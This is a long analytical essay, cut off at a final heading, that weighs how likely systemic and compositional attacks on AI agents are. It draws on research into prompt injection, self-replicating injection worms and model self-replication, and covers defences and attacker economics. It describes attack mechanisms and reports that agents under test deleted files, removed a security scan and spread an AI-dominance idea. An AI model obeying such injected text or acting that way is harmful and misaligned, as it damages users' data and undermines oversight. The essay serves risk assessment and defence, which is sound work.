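# The likelihood of systemic and compositional attacks on AI agents

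## What systemic and compositional attacks on AI agents are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks such as browsing, sending email or running code. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), but this one is close to the brief's working description. Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have all put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025, according to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on agents' conflicts of interest. Some agents wait for the user's approval before each action, while others run a whole workflow unsupervised. Agents can also delegate parts of a task to sub-agents.

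A language model receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker. For example, a shopper might ask an agent to summarise a web page about a kettle, not knowing that the seller has hidden an instruction in the page's code for any AI reading it to write a five-star review instead. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (listed on the preprint repository SSRN with the date 28 March 2026), gives a similar example. The seller needs no access to the model or to the shopper's computer. Anyone who can post a public review, leave a comment or send a calendar invitation can plant instructions in the same way. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting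 Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests six leading models on this premise.

Researchers score such tests by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on what they count as the goal. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment by Verma and Yadav (2025) on 280 static web pages, in which hidden instructions altered a model's summary in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. They also cite WASP, a benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues (2025), in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios. The agents finished what the attacker wanted much less often, so quoting 86% as the rate of successful attacks overstates it considerably.

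### From one agent to many

In the kettle example, one agent misleads one shopper. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of hostile content an "agent trap" and sort traps into six classes by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, the dynamics among many agents, and the human who supervises. They call traps that target the dynamics among agents systemic. A systemic attack causes large-scale failure by exploiting how many agents react alike or react to one another.

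An attacker can exploit the similarity between agents. Many agents run on a small number of models with similar training data, so Franklin and colleagues expect them to give highly correlated responses to the same stimulus. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if agents failed independently. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a 1% chance of believing a particular false report. If they err independently, about ten will believe it, and the chance that thirty or more do is below one in a million. If all 1,000 are copies of one model that either falls for the report or does not, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fall for it together. Correlation also helps the attacker prepare, since a report that fools one copy in a private test will probably fool the rest.

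In a systemic trap, an attacker arranges what AI agents see so that their individually sensible choices add up to a disaster. Franklin and colleagues draw on the study of social dilemmas, where a choice that is tolerable from one person, such as littering or driving aggressively, is ruinous when everybody makes it. Such dilemmas normally arise on their own, but in a systemic trap the attacker creates one deliberately. The paper describes five ways to do this.

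A congestion trap is a false or exaggerated signal that something scarce is available, such as an empty road or a good, cheap stock. It causes damage by making thousands of similar agents pursue the same thing at the same moment. For example, data-gathering agents could knock a website offline by all trying to fetch one valuable file.

In an interdependence cascade, agents react to one another in sequence. One agent's reaction changes the price or another signal that the others are watching, and they react to that change, so a small first move grows. The historical model is the 2010 Flash Crash in US markets. Franklin and colleagues imagine a single fabricated financial report triggering such a cascade. Self-replicating injections also belong in this category. They are planted instructions that make an agent copy them to places where other agents will read them.

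In tacit collusion, competing pricing agents coordinate without exchanging messages. An attacker can cause this by doctoring a public signal that they all follow, such as a demand index, which the agents learn to use to keep prices high together. The attacker can plausibly deny the manipulation because a slightly wrong index looks like an ordinary mistake.

In a compositional fragment trap, the attacker splits a harmful instruction into pieces that each look innocent and leaves them in separate places, such as a web page, an email and a calendar note. A filter that checks each piece separately finds nothing wrong. The pieces form the harmful instruction only when cooperating agents combine what they have read.

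In a Sybil attack, one actor runs many fake identities. A group of agents that votes, ranks or deliberates then counts that actor as many participants, and may reach the wrong answer as a result.

Compositional fragments differ from the other attacks in this list. Congestion, cascades, collusion and Sybil attacks all depend on many agents, real or fake, but a split instruction could succeed against two agents in one office and harm one person. It may need only one agent, since an agent that reads an email and then a web page also combines what it has read. It is therefore better to define a compositional attack without reference to scale, as an attack whose parts look harmless separately and become harmful when a system combines them. A systemic attack need not be compositional, since it can consist of one undivided message. The likelihood of a systemic attack depends on how similar agents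 are and how tightly they are coupled, while the likelihood of a compositional attack depends on whether any safeguard examines the assembled text. The two need separate probability estimates, and evidence that one is unlikely should barely change the estimate for the other.

A systemic attack also needs an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the DeepMind traps alongside researchers' argument that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system with no adversary present. Such an accident may look identical to an attack from outside, but it would not be a systemic attack.

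### Theoretical or not

Franklin and colleagues say that some content-injection and behavioural-control traps are better-understood threats. They call systemic traps and traps aimed at human overseers "a more theoretical attack surface", which they expect to emerge once economies of agents reach scale. They describe the evidence for systemic risks as preliminary and compositional fragments as "currently more hypothetical". Many of the categories have no standard benchmark, so nobody knows how robust deployed agents are against them.

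Matija Franklin, the paper's first author, took a different tone in public, writing on X: "These [attacks] aren't theoretical. Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks." The Decoder quotes this in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, a news report that shows how qualifications tend to get lost in coverage. Its headline describes the traps as hijacking agents "in the wild". The report ranks systemic traps as probably the most dangerous category, but the paper contains no such ranking. It mentions the complaint about missing benchmarks but omits both "more theoretical" and "more hypothetical". "Most dangerous" may be a fair description of how bad a systemic attack would be, but a hurried reader will take it as a statement about how likely one is.

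Did Franklin contradict the paper? Mostly not. "Theoretical" can mean that nobody has built such an attack, or that nobody has used one on a victim, and the post and the paper seem to be using different meanings. Much of the quarrel goes away if people say how far the evidence for a given attack has got. Six steps are enough:

1. Argued: someone has described a mechanism and given reasons to think it would work.
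2. Simulated: the attack works in a test environment that researchers built.
3. Shown on a real product: researchers make it work on a system that people actually use.
4. Attempted in the wild: someone tries it outside research settings, whether or not the attempt succeeds.
5. Successful in the wild: an attacker reaches the goal against a real target.
6. Repeated with serious loss: it happens more than once, and the damage is large.

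The five systemic traps stand at different heights on this ladder, even if one goes only by the evidence in the paper itself.

Cascades are at step 2. Gu and colleagues (2024), whom Franklin and colleagues cite, put a doctored image into the memory of one simulated agent. The image spread through the agents' conversations until nearly all of them had stopped following their safety rules. This is a proof of concept by ordinary standards, though the experimenters set up the population.

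Congestion is somewhere between steps 1 and 2. Game theory going back to the 1970s supports it, as do experiments in which simple learning programs crowd onto the same resource unless their designers add a countermeasure. Other experiments show that hostile behaviour or messages can push such programs into bad strategies. These programs are much simpler than a language model with a browser, and it is not known whether the results carry over.

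Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) found that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. This is good evidence that algorithms can collude tacitly on their own, so spontaneous collusion has reached step 2. Nobody was planting signals for the algorithms, though, so the possibility of an attacker causing collusion is still only an argument on the evidence cited here.

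Sybil attacks have progressed furthest, if attacks on systems other than AI agents count. Researchers have fed navigation apps false traffic data from non-existent "ghost riders", herding drivers towards a single chokepoint. This would be step 3 if the targets had been AI agents, but they were navigation apps and their human users. For AI agents, the evidence is at step 2. Cui and Du (2025) showed that simulated fake agents can pass for independent voices and pull a group to a wrong consensus. Any claim about which step an attack has reached therefore needs to include the kind of system attacked.

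Compositional fragments are at step 1, with some support from work on backdoors, which are hidden responses that someone has built into a model. Several scattered keys can jointly trigger a backdoor. Franklin and colleagues extend this to several agents that each hold one key, and they say that this extension is an inference.

So Franklin's post is accurate if "every type" refers to the six broad classes, since the systemic class contains at least one working simulation. It isn't accurate for every trap within that class. The paper's caution is also justified, because none of its systemic traps gets past step 3, and none gets past step 2 against AI agents. By comparison, the paper includes a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) in which one crafted email made Microsoft's M365 Copilot send out confidential data, so an ordinary attack on a single assistant has reached step 3. People still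 disagree about whether systemic and compositional attacks will move from step 2 to step 5, and how quickly.

The ladder ranks evidence and does not predict when an attack will reach each step. An attack can stay at step 3 for years because criminals have easier ways to make money. It can also skip steps, since attackers don't need to wait for a published simulation. Repeating a claim does not move an attack up the ladder. The Singapore document draws on the DeepMind framework, and so does Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced up to $10 million for outside researchers. Both show that serious people think the problem deserves money and attention. Neither adds an experiment, so treating them as two further pieces of evidence would mean counting the framework three times.

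### What "imminent" should mean

The statements about timing are even vaguer. In the funding announcement, Google DeepMind said it expected millions of agents from different organisations to be interacting "soon", and admitted that it lacked the tools to predict, measure and monitor the sudden changes in group behaviour that might follow. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, was a little more specific in an interview with Heaven (2026), in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*. He thought it would take a few more months before enough agents were working throughout the economy for the risks to be a real concern.

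Shah made this forecast in June 2026. A few months later, nobody can judge it right or wrong, because it gives no number of agents and no probability. It is also about exposure, the point at which an attack would have something large to hit, and that can come long before anyone attacks. This is hardly a criticism of Shah, who was talking to a journalist and making a case for early research. But an analyst can't use the word "imminent" if it rests on remarks like this.

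A claim that a systemic or compositional attack is "imminent" is usable if it gives the probability of reaching a specific step by a specific date. An example is "a 5% probability that a compositional attack on AI agents succeeds in the wild by 31 December 2027", where the 5% is only a placeholder. Two people who both say "imminent" may disagree widely once they give a step, date and probability, and a supposed alarmist and a supposed sceptic may agree. Someone could consistently give a 95% probability to step 3 and 2% to step 6 by the same date.

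The form also exposes inconsistent forecasts. If reaching a higher step counts as having passed the lower ones, a higher step cannot be more likely than a lower one. A forecaster who gives 5% to a success in the wild cannot give 8% to repeated serious loss by the same date, or 3% to an attempt. The probability of reaching a given step also cannot fall as the deadline moves later.

Estimating the number is harder. Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per year, or per opportunity, in a set of comparable cases called the reference class. An attack that has never succeeded has no direct record to count, so the estimate depends mostly on which cases the forecaster treats as comparable.

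A forecast also has to specify who would know that an attack had succeeded. Franklin and colleagues warn that a trap's effects may surface long after the agent encountered it, and that it is difficult to trace a bad output back to the content that caused it. An attack could reach step 5 without anyone noticing, or the victim could blame a software fault. A forecast that people can check later therefore has to be about documented cases, for instance ones where the victim, the vendor or an outside investigator has published an account. A documented success is less likely than a success, and the gap could be wide for attacks designed to look harmless in every part.

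## The case that such attacks are close

The argument that a large attack on AI agents is near has four parts. Researchers have already demonstrated each component of such an attack. People are connecting agents to email, files and chat, where strangers can reach them. Automated tools now find working prompt injections more often than human experts do. And because agents read what other agents write, one successful injection could spread to many of them.

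Daniel Miessler, a security writer, combines these parts into a dated scenario in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (2026). Computer worms are ordinarily programs that spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything, but Miessler's worm is a piece of text. In his scenario, openly available models match OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Fable 5 by early 2027 at the latest. Meanwhile, a criminal group or a government has spent months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and other ways to reach people's AI. It waits until enough of those people have agents reading their messages, then sends out injections that work on both closed and open models. Each injection makes the victim's agent hand over private data and then forward the injection to the victim's contacts.

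Miessler gives his story a time window, which most warnings lack, but no probability. The story also requires all six of its steps to come true. If each had an 80% chance independent of the others, the story would have about a 26% chance, though other routes to the same disaster would make the disaster itself more likely. The weakest step is that attackers hold back. An analyst would see no worms whether attackers were waiting or didn't exist, so on this view the lack of such worms so far is almost no evidence either way. Waiting is also risky for attackers, because a rival may strike first or a lab may fix the vulnerability.

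The four parts have better support than the story as a whole. On components, the Russian news report *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) mentions a test of eleven popular agents in which instructions planted in project files could push ten of them towards running a dangerous command in at least some scenarios. On automation, The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacking model, succeeds in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Few criminals could copy GPT-Red, since OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. But an experiment described below suggests that attackers might manage with much less.

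The nearest example of a single successful attack reaching many agents is "HalluSquatting". Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, reports that researchers found nine popular AI platforms susceptible to this attack, which exploits models' false statements to assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The attacker exploits a mistake that many agents share, so no agent has to pass anything to another, whereas most of the argument that such attacks are close depends on agents infecting each other.

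### Injections that copy themselves

The first experiments date from 2024. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated a doctored image spreading among up to a million agents. Cohen and colleagues built an email version, Morris II, whose name recalls the 1988 internet worm. Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, reports that it could steal data as well as spread, and that the team tried it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. These experiments all took place in a laboratory setting, as Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* reports, and used models that are now very old.

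*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that early worms of this kind spread through shared memory that stores incoming text and images unaltered, so the system copies them without anyone having to persuade an agent to pass them on. These worms are therefore good evidence about the risks of that memory design, but weaker evidence about agents that choose what to write down.

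In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked a more realistic target, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously, keeps its settings between sessions and can send messages on several platforms. It had over 40,000 active instances in March 2026. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, running contaminated installation instructions immediately infects an agent's context and files. People use OpenClaw outside the lab, so self-replicating injections have reached step 3 of the ladder if an experiment under the researchers' own control counts.

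OpenAI added its own finding on 25 September 2026 in a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, the company discovered these injections in June while using GPT-Red to toughen GPT-5.6. OpenAI had given the attacking model the extra goal of making the target repeat the injection somewhere public, so the model did not come up with replication on its own.

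In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. The agent's reply quoted the whole email, including a hidden instruction, so the recipient's agent would have read the instruction too. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes worse cases, in which one agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file, and another removed a security scan from a build script.

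These agents used simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effects outside training and evaluation. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. More importantly, as Cross notes, the published examples show a single agent reproducing an injection, not an injection spreading through a chain of agents. So they show that an agent can copy an injection, but not how often the next agent would obey it.

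An attack in Slack, the workplace chat service, also worked on the larger GPT-5.5. Antipov explains that the first message contained no forbidden command and only led the agent to other data, which held further parts of the instruction. The agent gradually moved away from its user's task. This is the only result here that bears on compositional attacks, and it involved only one agent. The rest of the argument that such attacks are close concerns systemic attacks.

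### What spreads, and how far

*Mind Viruses* has the most informative numbers. Papadopoulos and colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, define a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes agents that adopt it to pass it on. To produce the best ones, they had a language model rewrite candidate texts over several generations and kept whichever spread most. This search method is basic, far simpler than GPT-Red, although they still call the results somewhat costly to construct.

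They first tried a team of six agents sharing a software project. One agent started out infected and could only send direct messages. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the planted idea at the end. Harmless ideas, such as a deep love of whales, spread on most models. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

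Adoption was low when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince the others. Serious misbehaviour was also rare. In the trials with the AI-dominance idea on Gemini 3 Flash, agents often wrote files to preserve the idea, but they escalated to sending commands over the network in only one trial in twenty.

A worm has to survive many such steps, so the second experiment chained them together. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only what they had saved in files. The newly infected agents then met fresh ones, for up to ten rounds.

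Ideologies often dissolved along the way, as in a game of telephone. One text began by promoting American dominance and ended as a framework about the importance of the computer's own operating system. The infection rate held up, but the message didn't. Concrete instructions lasted much better, because agents tended to copy them word for word. The researchers got four of these to spread at steady rates on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash:

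- leaving a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency
- secretly marking files in a software project
- deleting a user's personal files
- running an installation script from an unknown source.

A fifth instruction, to steal secrets, failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 after several attempts and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. This counts against Miessler, whose worm is meant to steal secrets. But the failure comes from one search by one team, and a determined attacker would search for longer.

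Stronger models generally resisted better, with exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in the chain. Even when the experimenters planted the text in its own instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 had resisted the AI-dominance idea in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the concrete instructions as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's resistance to one kind of text is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

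The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where their texts competed with ordinary posts. The same search methods failed there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and reposting diluted the text until it no longer convinced other agents. The only moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, was a hybrid in which an installation script overwrote the agent's core instructions, much as conventional malware would. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are "a real but currently limited risk", which seems right on their evidence.

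### Worms that carry a model

News reports use "AI worm" both for these injected texts and for malware that uses a language model to break into computers. The texts spread when agents obey them, so they need a victim with an agent but don't need a software flaw. The malware needs a flaw or a weak password, and it can infect devices that have no agent, such as a smart oven. Training models to ignore injections would not protect those devices.

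In Anthropic's report of 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*) ask whether a small model could act as malware by breaking into cheap internet-connected devices, installing itself and spreading from there. A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got itself or another model running on eight of the nine hardware types they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps, and GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach that level by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after.

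Such a worm might spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman suggest a doubling time of days, and at three days per doubling, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month. The worm would be hard to stop because it would have no central machine to switch off. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a program divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes, using a little power from each. Mousicos credits Anthropic with first identifying the threat, but Zhou and Freeman themselves cite earlier work in which agents copied model weights, the numbers that make up a model, across a cluster of machines.

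Others have built worms of this type under controlled conditions. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, describes one that used openly available models to find and exploit weaknesses on an isolated laboratory network. The code for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* is under access controls, and the researchers plan to vet anyone who asks to see it.

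None of this is direct evidence for a systemic attack on AI agents, because the victims are mostly ordinary computers and gadgets. Anthropic's report therefore shouldn't raise a forecaster's probability of an injection worm. The report is relevant to arguments from components, however. Zhou and Freeman found that small models could do many of the steps but still made mistakes when combining them. Showing that each part of an attack works is far from showing that the whole attack works, and that gap may or may not close quickly.

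### The reproduction number

Whether an injection dies out or takes off depends on its reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for diseases. For agents, R is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. A simple version multiplies three things:

R = contacts × chance that the text is passed on × chance that the reader obeys

Suppose a compromised agent has five contacts, has a 0.6 chance of passing the text to each one, and each contact that reads it has a 0.1 chance of obeying. Then R = 5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. The first agent compromises 0.3 others on average, those compromise 0.09, and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 agents including the first. If the contacts are independent, about 73% of such outbreaks stop at the first agent.

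When R is above 1, the worm keeps spreading to more agents until there are none left to infect or somebody intervenes. With R = 2, the tenth round alone adds about a thousand agents.

If only the number of contacts changed, the worm would need 17 instead of five to raise R from 0.3 to above 1. If only obedience changed, readers would have to obey more than a third of the time. Better forwarding alone would not be enough, since R would reach only 0.5 even if forwarding were certain. Moderate changes to all three can be enough, however, since ten contacts, a 0.8 chance of forwarding and a 0.15 chance of obedience give R = 1.2.

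OpenAI's own tests offer a starting point for a realistic value of obedience. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect injections succeeded at average rates between 2.94% and 3.77% on the three GPT-5.6 models. At 3.77%, with the same 0.6 chance of forwarding, a worm needs 45 contacts to keep spreading.

Email could supply that many contacts. If someone has 500 people in an address book and one in ten lets an agent read mail and send replies unsupervised, that person has 50 relevant contacts, and R is about 1.1. If only one in a hundred does, there are five relevant contacts and R is about 0.1. So a worm could cross the threshold as more people use such agents, even if the attack itself doesn't improve. The strongest version of Miessler's argument is about this share, and a survey of how many people let agents send email unsupervised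 would test it better than another demonstration.

The 3.77% figure may also misstate the real risk. TechRepublic warns that it measures attempts in test environments, not the chance of a real breach. It is an average over many attacks, but an attacker can test privately and send only the best one, which might do far better. Some victims will also be running older models. On the other hand, a worm must make each agent both carry out the harmful act and copy the worm, which should be harder than making it do only one.

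The chain experiment gives much higher values because the researchers had bred the texts for those conditions. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the same arithmetic differently. If each encounter has a chance *p* of passing on the infection, exponential spread needs more than 1/*p* encounters per agent. Agents that had stored the text in their core instructions, a file the system shows them at every start, infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that had stored it elsewhere infected 17%. Since 88% of infected agents had stored it in their core instructions, the overall rate is about 50%, and exponential spread needs more than roughly two encounters per agent.

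However, real agents rarely talk privately with a stranger while they have no other task. In the same experiment, infection rates fell when agents had tasks to do, mostly because a compromised agent focused on its task and did not pass the text on. Rates also fell substantially when the agents thought they were on social media.

A worm's author also faces a trade-off. If agents copy the text word for word, it stays effective, but an email provider can search for identical messages and delete them in bulk. If agents paraphrase the text, it is harder to search for, but it becomes less effective with each retelling because of the telephone effect.

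An attack can still be large when R is below 1, meaning that the spread cannot sustain itself. The expected total number of compromised agents is the number the attacker compromises directly, divided by 1 − R. If an attacker reaches a million agents from an existing address list and a tenth of them obey, that is 100,000 compromised agents before any copying. At R = 0.3, copying adds about 43,000 more. This would be a disaster, and a systemic attack under the definition used here, even though the attacker compromised most of the agents directly. Evidence against worms is therefore weaker evidence against mass attacks on agents that all make the same mistake.

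### What defences do to the spread

The simplest defence in *Mind Viruses* was a short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's core instructions. It made the agent almost completely immune, and it held even when Papadopoulos and colleagues bred new texts specifically to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent also passed on its immunity by persuading the infected agent to remove the text.

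A warning would probably work less well against other injections. In tests on multi-agent medical systems, *The Model Knows Better* (2026) found that an instructional prompt reduced attack success only slightly. A defence that removes the injected sentences from a medical record lowered the rate to 4–7%, compared with 10–24% for the best existing alternative. One plausible reason warnings work better against self-copying text is that it has to contain an odd instruction to copy it, which a warned agent can recognise, while a sentence planted in a patient's record need not contain anything so conspicuous.

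Stronger measures change the system around the model. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a team of six agents, one coordinating the rest, to analyse financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack, using 50 texts for each, and then added four defences. Agents signed their messages and attached a record of where the content came from, filters checked text entering and leaving each agent, each agent could use only the tools its role required, and a monitor checked for unusual traffic. The table shows how often injections succeeded by each route.

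| Defence | Through outside content | From agent to agent | Through the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitor | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each measure mostly guards one route, so the combination does much better than any one alone. Across all attacks, including those typed directly by a user, Paul and Nandy report a fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results by category average about 3.2%, so one of the figures must be slightly off, but the improvement is large either way.

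The agent-to-agent column matters most for R. If the chance of forwarding is 0.6, an injection needs six contacts per agent to sustain itself at a 31% success rate, and 139 at 1.2%. The conversion is rough because Paul and Nandy counted any action outside an agent's role as a success, whether or not the agent copied the injection.

The defences may work less well in practice. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all old models, and used a fixed set of texts for each type of attack. An attacker who adapts to the defences may do much better. They cite Maloyan and Namiot's (2026) review of 78 studies, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. Paul and Nandy argue that signatures and tool restrictions are harder to get around than filters, because wording alone cannot forge a signature or give an agent a tool.

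The point about tools is convincing, but the one about signatures is less so, at least for worms. A compromised agent signs its messages with its own valid key, so hostile messages will still carry genuine signatures. The defence would have to depend mostly on the attached record of where the content came from, which would need to show that an instruction began in an outside document. All of this also assumes that one organisation controls every agent, whereas Miessler's worm travels by email between the agents of people who have never agreed on a scheme for signing messages.

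Between strangers, protection depends mostly on the model and on whoever writes its default instructions. OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, and expects its future models to resist such injections better. Warnings in the default instructions could arrive sooner, since they need no retraining, and they don't have to reach every agent. If each infected agent would otherwise infect five others, making just over 80% of agents immune brings R below 1. A popular agent's developers could cover most of its users with one change to the default settings. The remaining agents would still be exposed to direct attack, and they would probably include many that someone set up once, connected to an inbox and never updated.

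## The case that they remain mostly theoretical

A sceptic can accept every experiment described so far and still expect no serious systemic or compositional attack for years. The experiments concern what attackers could do, but most attackers want money and choose the cheapest method that works. As long as a simple prompt injection or a stolen password gets them into an account, a more elaborate attack on it earns them nothing extra.

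Attackers don't need a worm while simpler methods still work well against agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One team showed that a malicious browser extension needed only six lines of code to trigger Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks and make it read a user's email.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

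The economic argument is older than AI agents. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many are careless. An attacker who goes after everybody can't study each person. Learning the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, for example, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. The attacker has to pick one method and use it on the whole population, so the return depends on everyone's defences added together. Security experts often assume instead that people are only as safe as their weakest point, because a determined attacker will find it.

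*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) divides the attacker's work into choosing victims, getting in and turning access into money. Most security research and nearly all the experiments on AI agents are about getting in.

Making money from access is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves have to recruit go-betweens who pass the money on before the bank notices. One network of hijacked machines sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Criminals could buy hijacked computers in rich countries for $100 to $180 per thousand. At that price, the 100,000 compromised agents in the earlier mass-attack example would fetch $10,000 to $18,000. Those prices are old, and an agent with access to someone's inbox is probably worth more than a computer alone. Herley gave ransomware only a passing mention, and it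 became one of the most lucrative forms of cybercrime, so a new way to make money could likewise prove the sceptics wrong about agents.

Finding the right victims is also difficult. Suppose one person in 100 is a profitable target, and 90% of people with certain outward signs, such as an occupation or an address, are profitable. If only one person in 100,000 were profitable, just under 1% of people with the same signs would be. (Herley gives 0.09%, but this comes from an approximation that fails when the probability is as high as 90%.) This is a serious obstacle to compositional attacks. An attacker who splits an instruction between a web page and a calendar note needs a victim whose agent reads both, combines them and has access to something valuable, and outsiders can't easily see any of that.

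Herley's argument is much weaker for worms. It distinguishes attacks that need effort for each victim from scalable attacks, which take barely more effort as the number of victims grows. Worms are scalable, and Herley thinks everyone has to defend against scalable attacks. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley as saying in a talk that with such attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible". A self-replicating injection would be scalable. So would a compositional attack if millions of people used the same assistant with the same default connections, since the attacker would have to design the split only once.

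Scalable attacks are conspicuous, which is a big drawback for the attacker. Defenders notice them, and so do rival criminals, who copy them. An attacker who releases an injection worm might get one successful run before the AI companies respond.

### Research attacks and real attacks

Machine-learning security researchers have already argued at length about whether the attacks they study are mostly theoretical. They have published many ways to fool a model by altering its input slightly. The most powerful methods use the model's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input affects the output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone outside research uses gradients this way.

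Apruzzese and colleagues found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector's results were uncertain for about 9,000 pages, which needed review by a human expert. They report that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

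Researchers also measure the effort behind an attack differently from how attackers would. They usually count queries, meaning the number of times the attacker tries something on the model. In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack that used fewer queries may well have taken more work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from leading security conferences and found 88 on attacking or defending machine learning. Three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Research on AI agents has much the same gap, since an attack success rate doesn't include the weeks someone spent preparing the attack.

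Attacks can also succeed less often in practice than in published studies. Studies of black-box attacks on image classifiers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that these attacks did worse against real cloud services.

The sceptics' evidence is incomplete, however. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove that attackers never use gradients. Their phishing sample contained only pages that had made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

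The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect. Fooling a model with gradients takes mathematics and, usually, access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites lack of access as one reason such attacks remain impractical against network intrusion detection systems. A prompt injection is written in ordinary language, so anyone can write one. People are already trying, though SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google saw no sign of attackers using published research at scale.

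The expensive part of a systemic attack is more likely to be the engineering. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that criminals' main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks". Variation is especially hard for an injection worm, which works best when every copy is identical.

Even when a new attack would be profitable, criminals may be slow to develop it. Developing an attack on a software flaw takes a large initial investment, so Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers will mostly exploit one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to move to new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. If the same holds for AI agents, an attacker with one working injection for a popular agent has little reason to develop a second,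 let alone a worm. This argument bears more on when such attacks will come than on whether they will.

### What attackers have done with cheap AI

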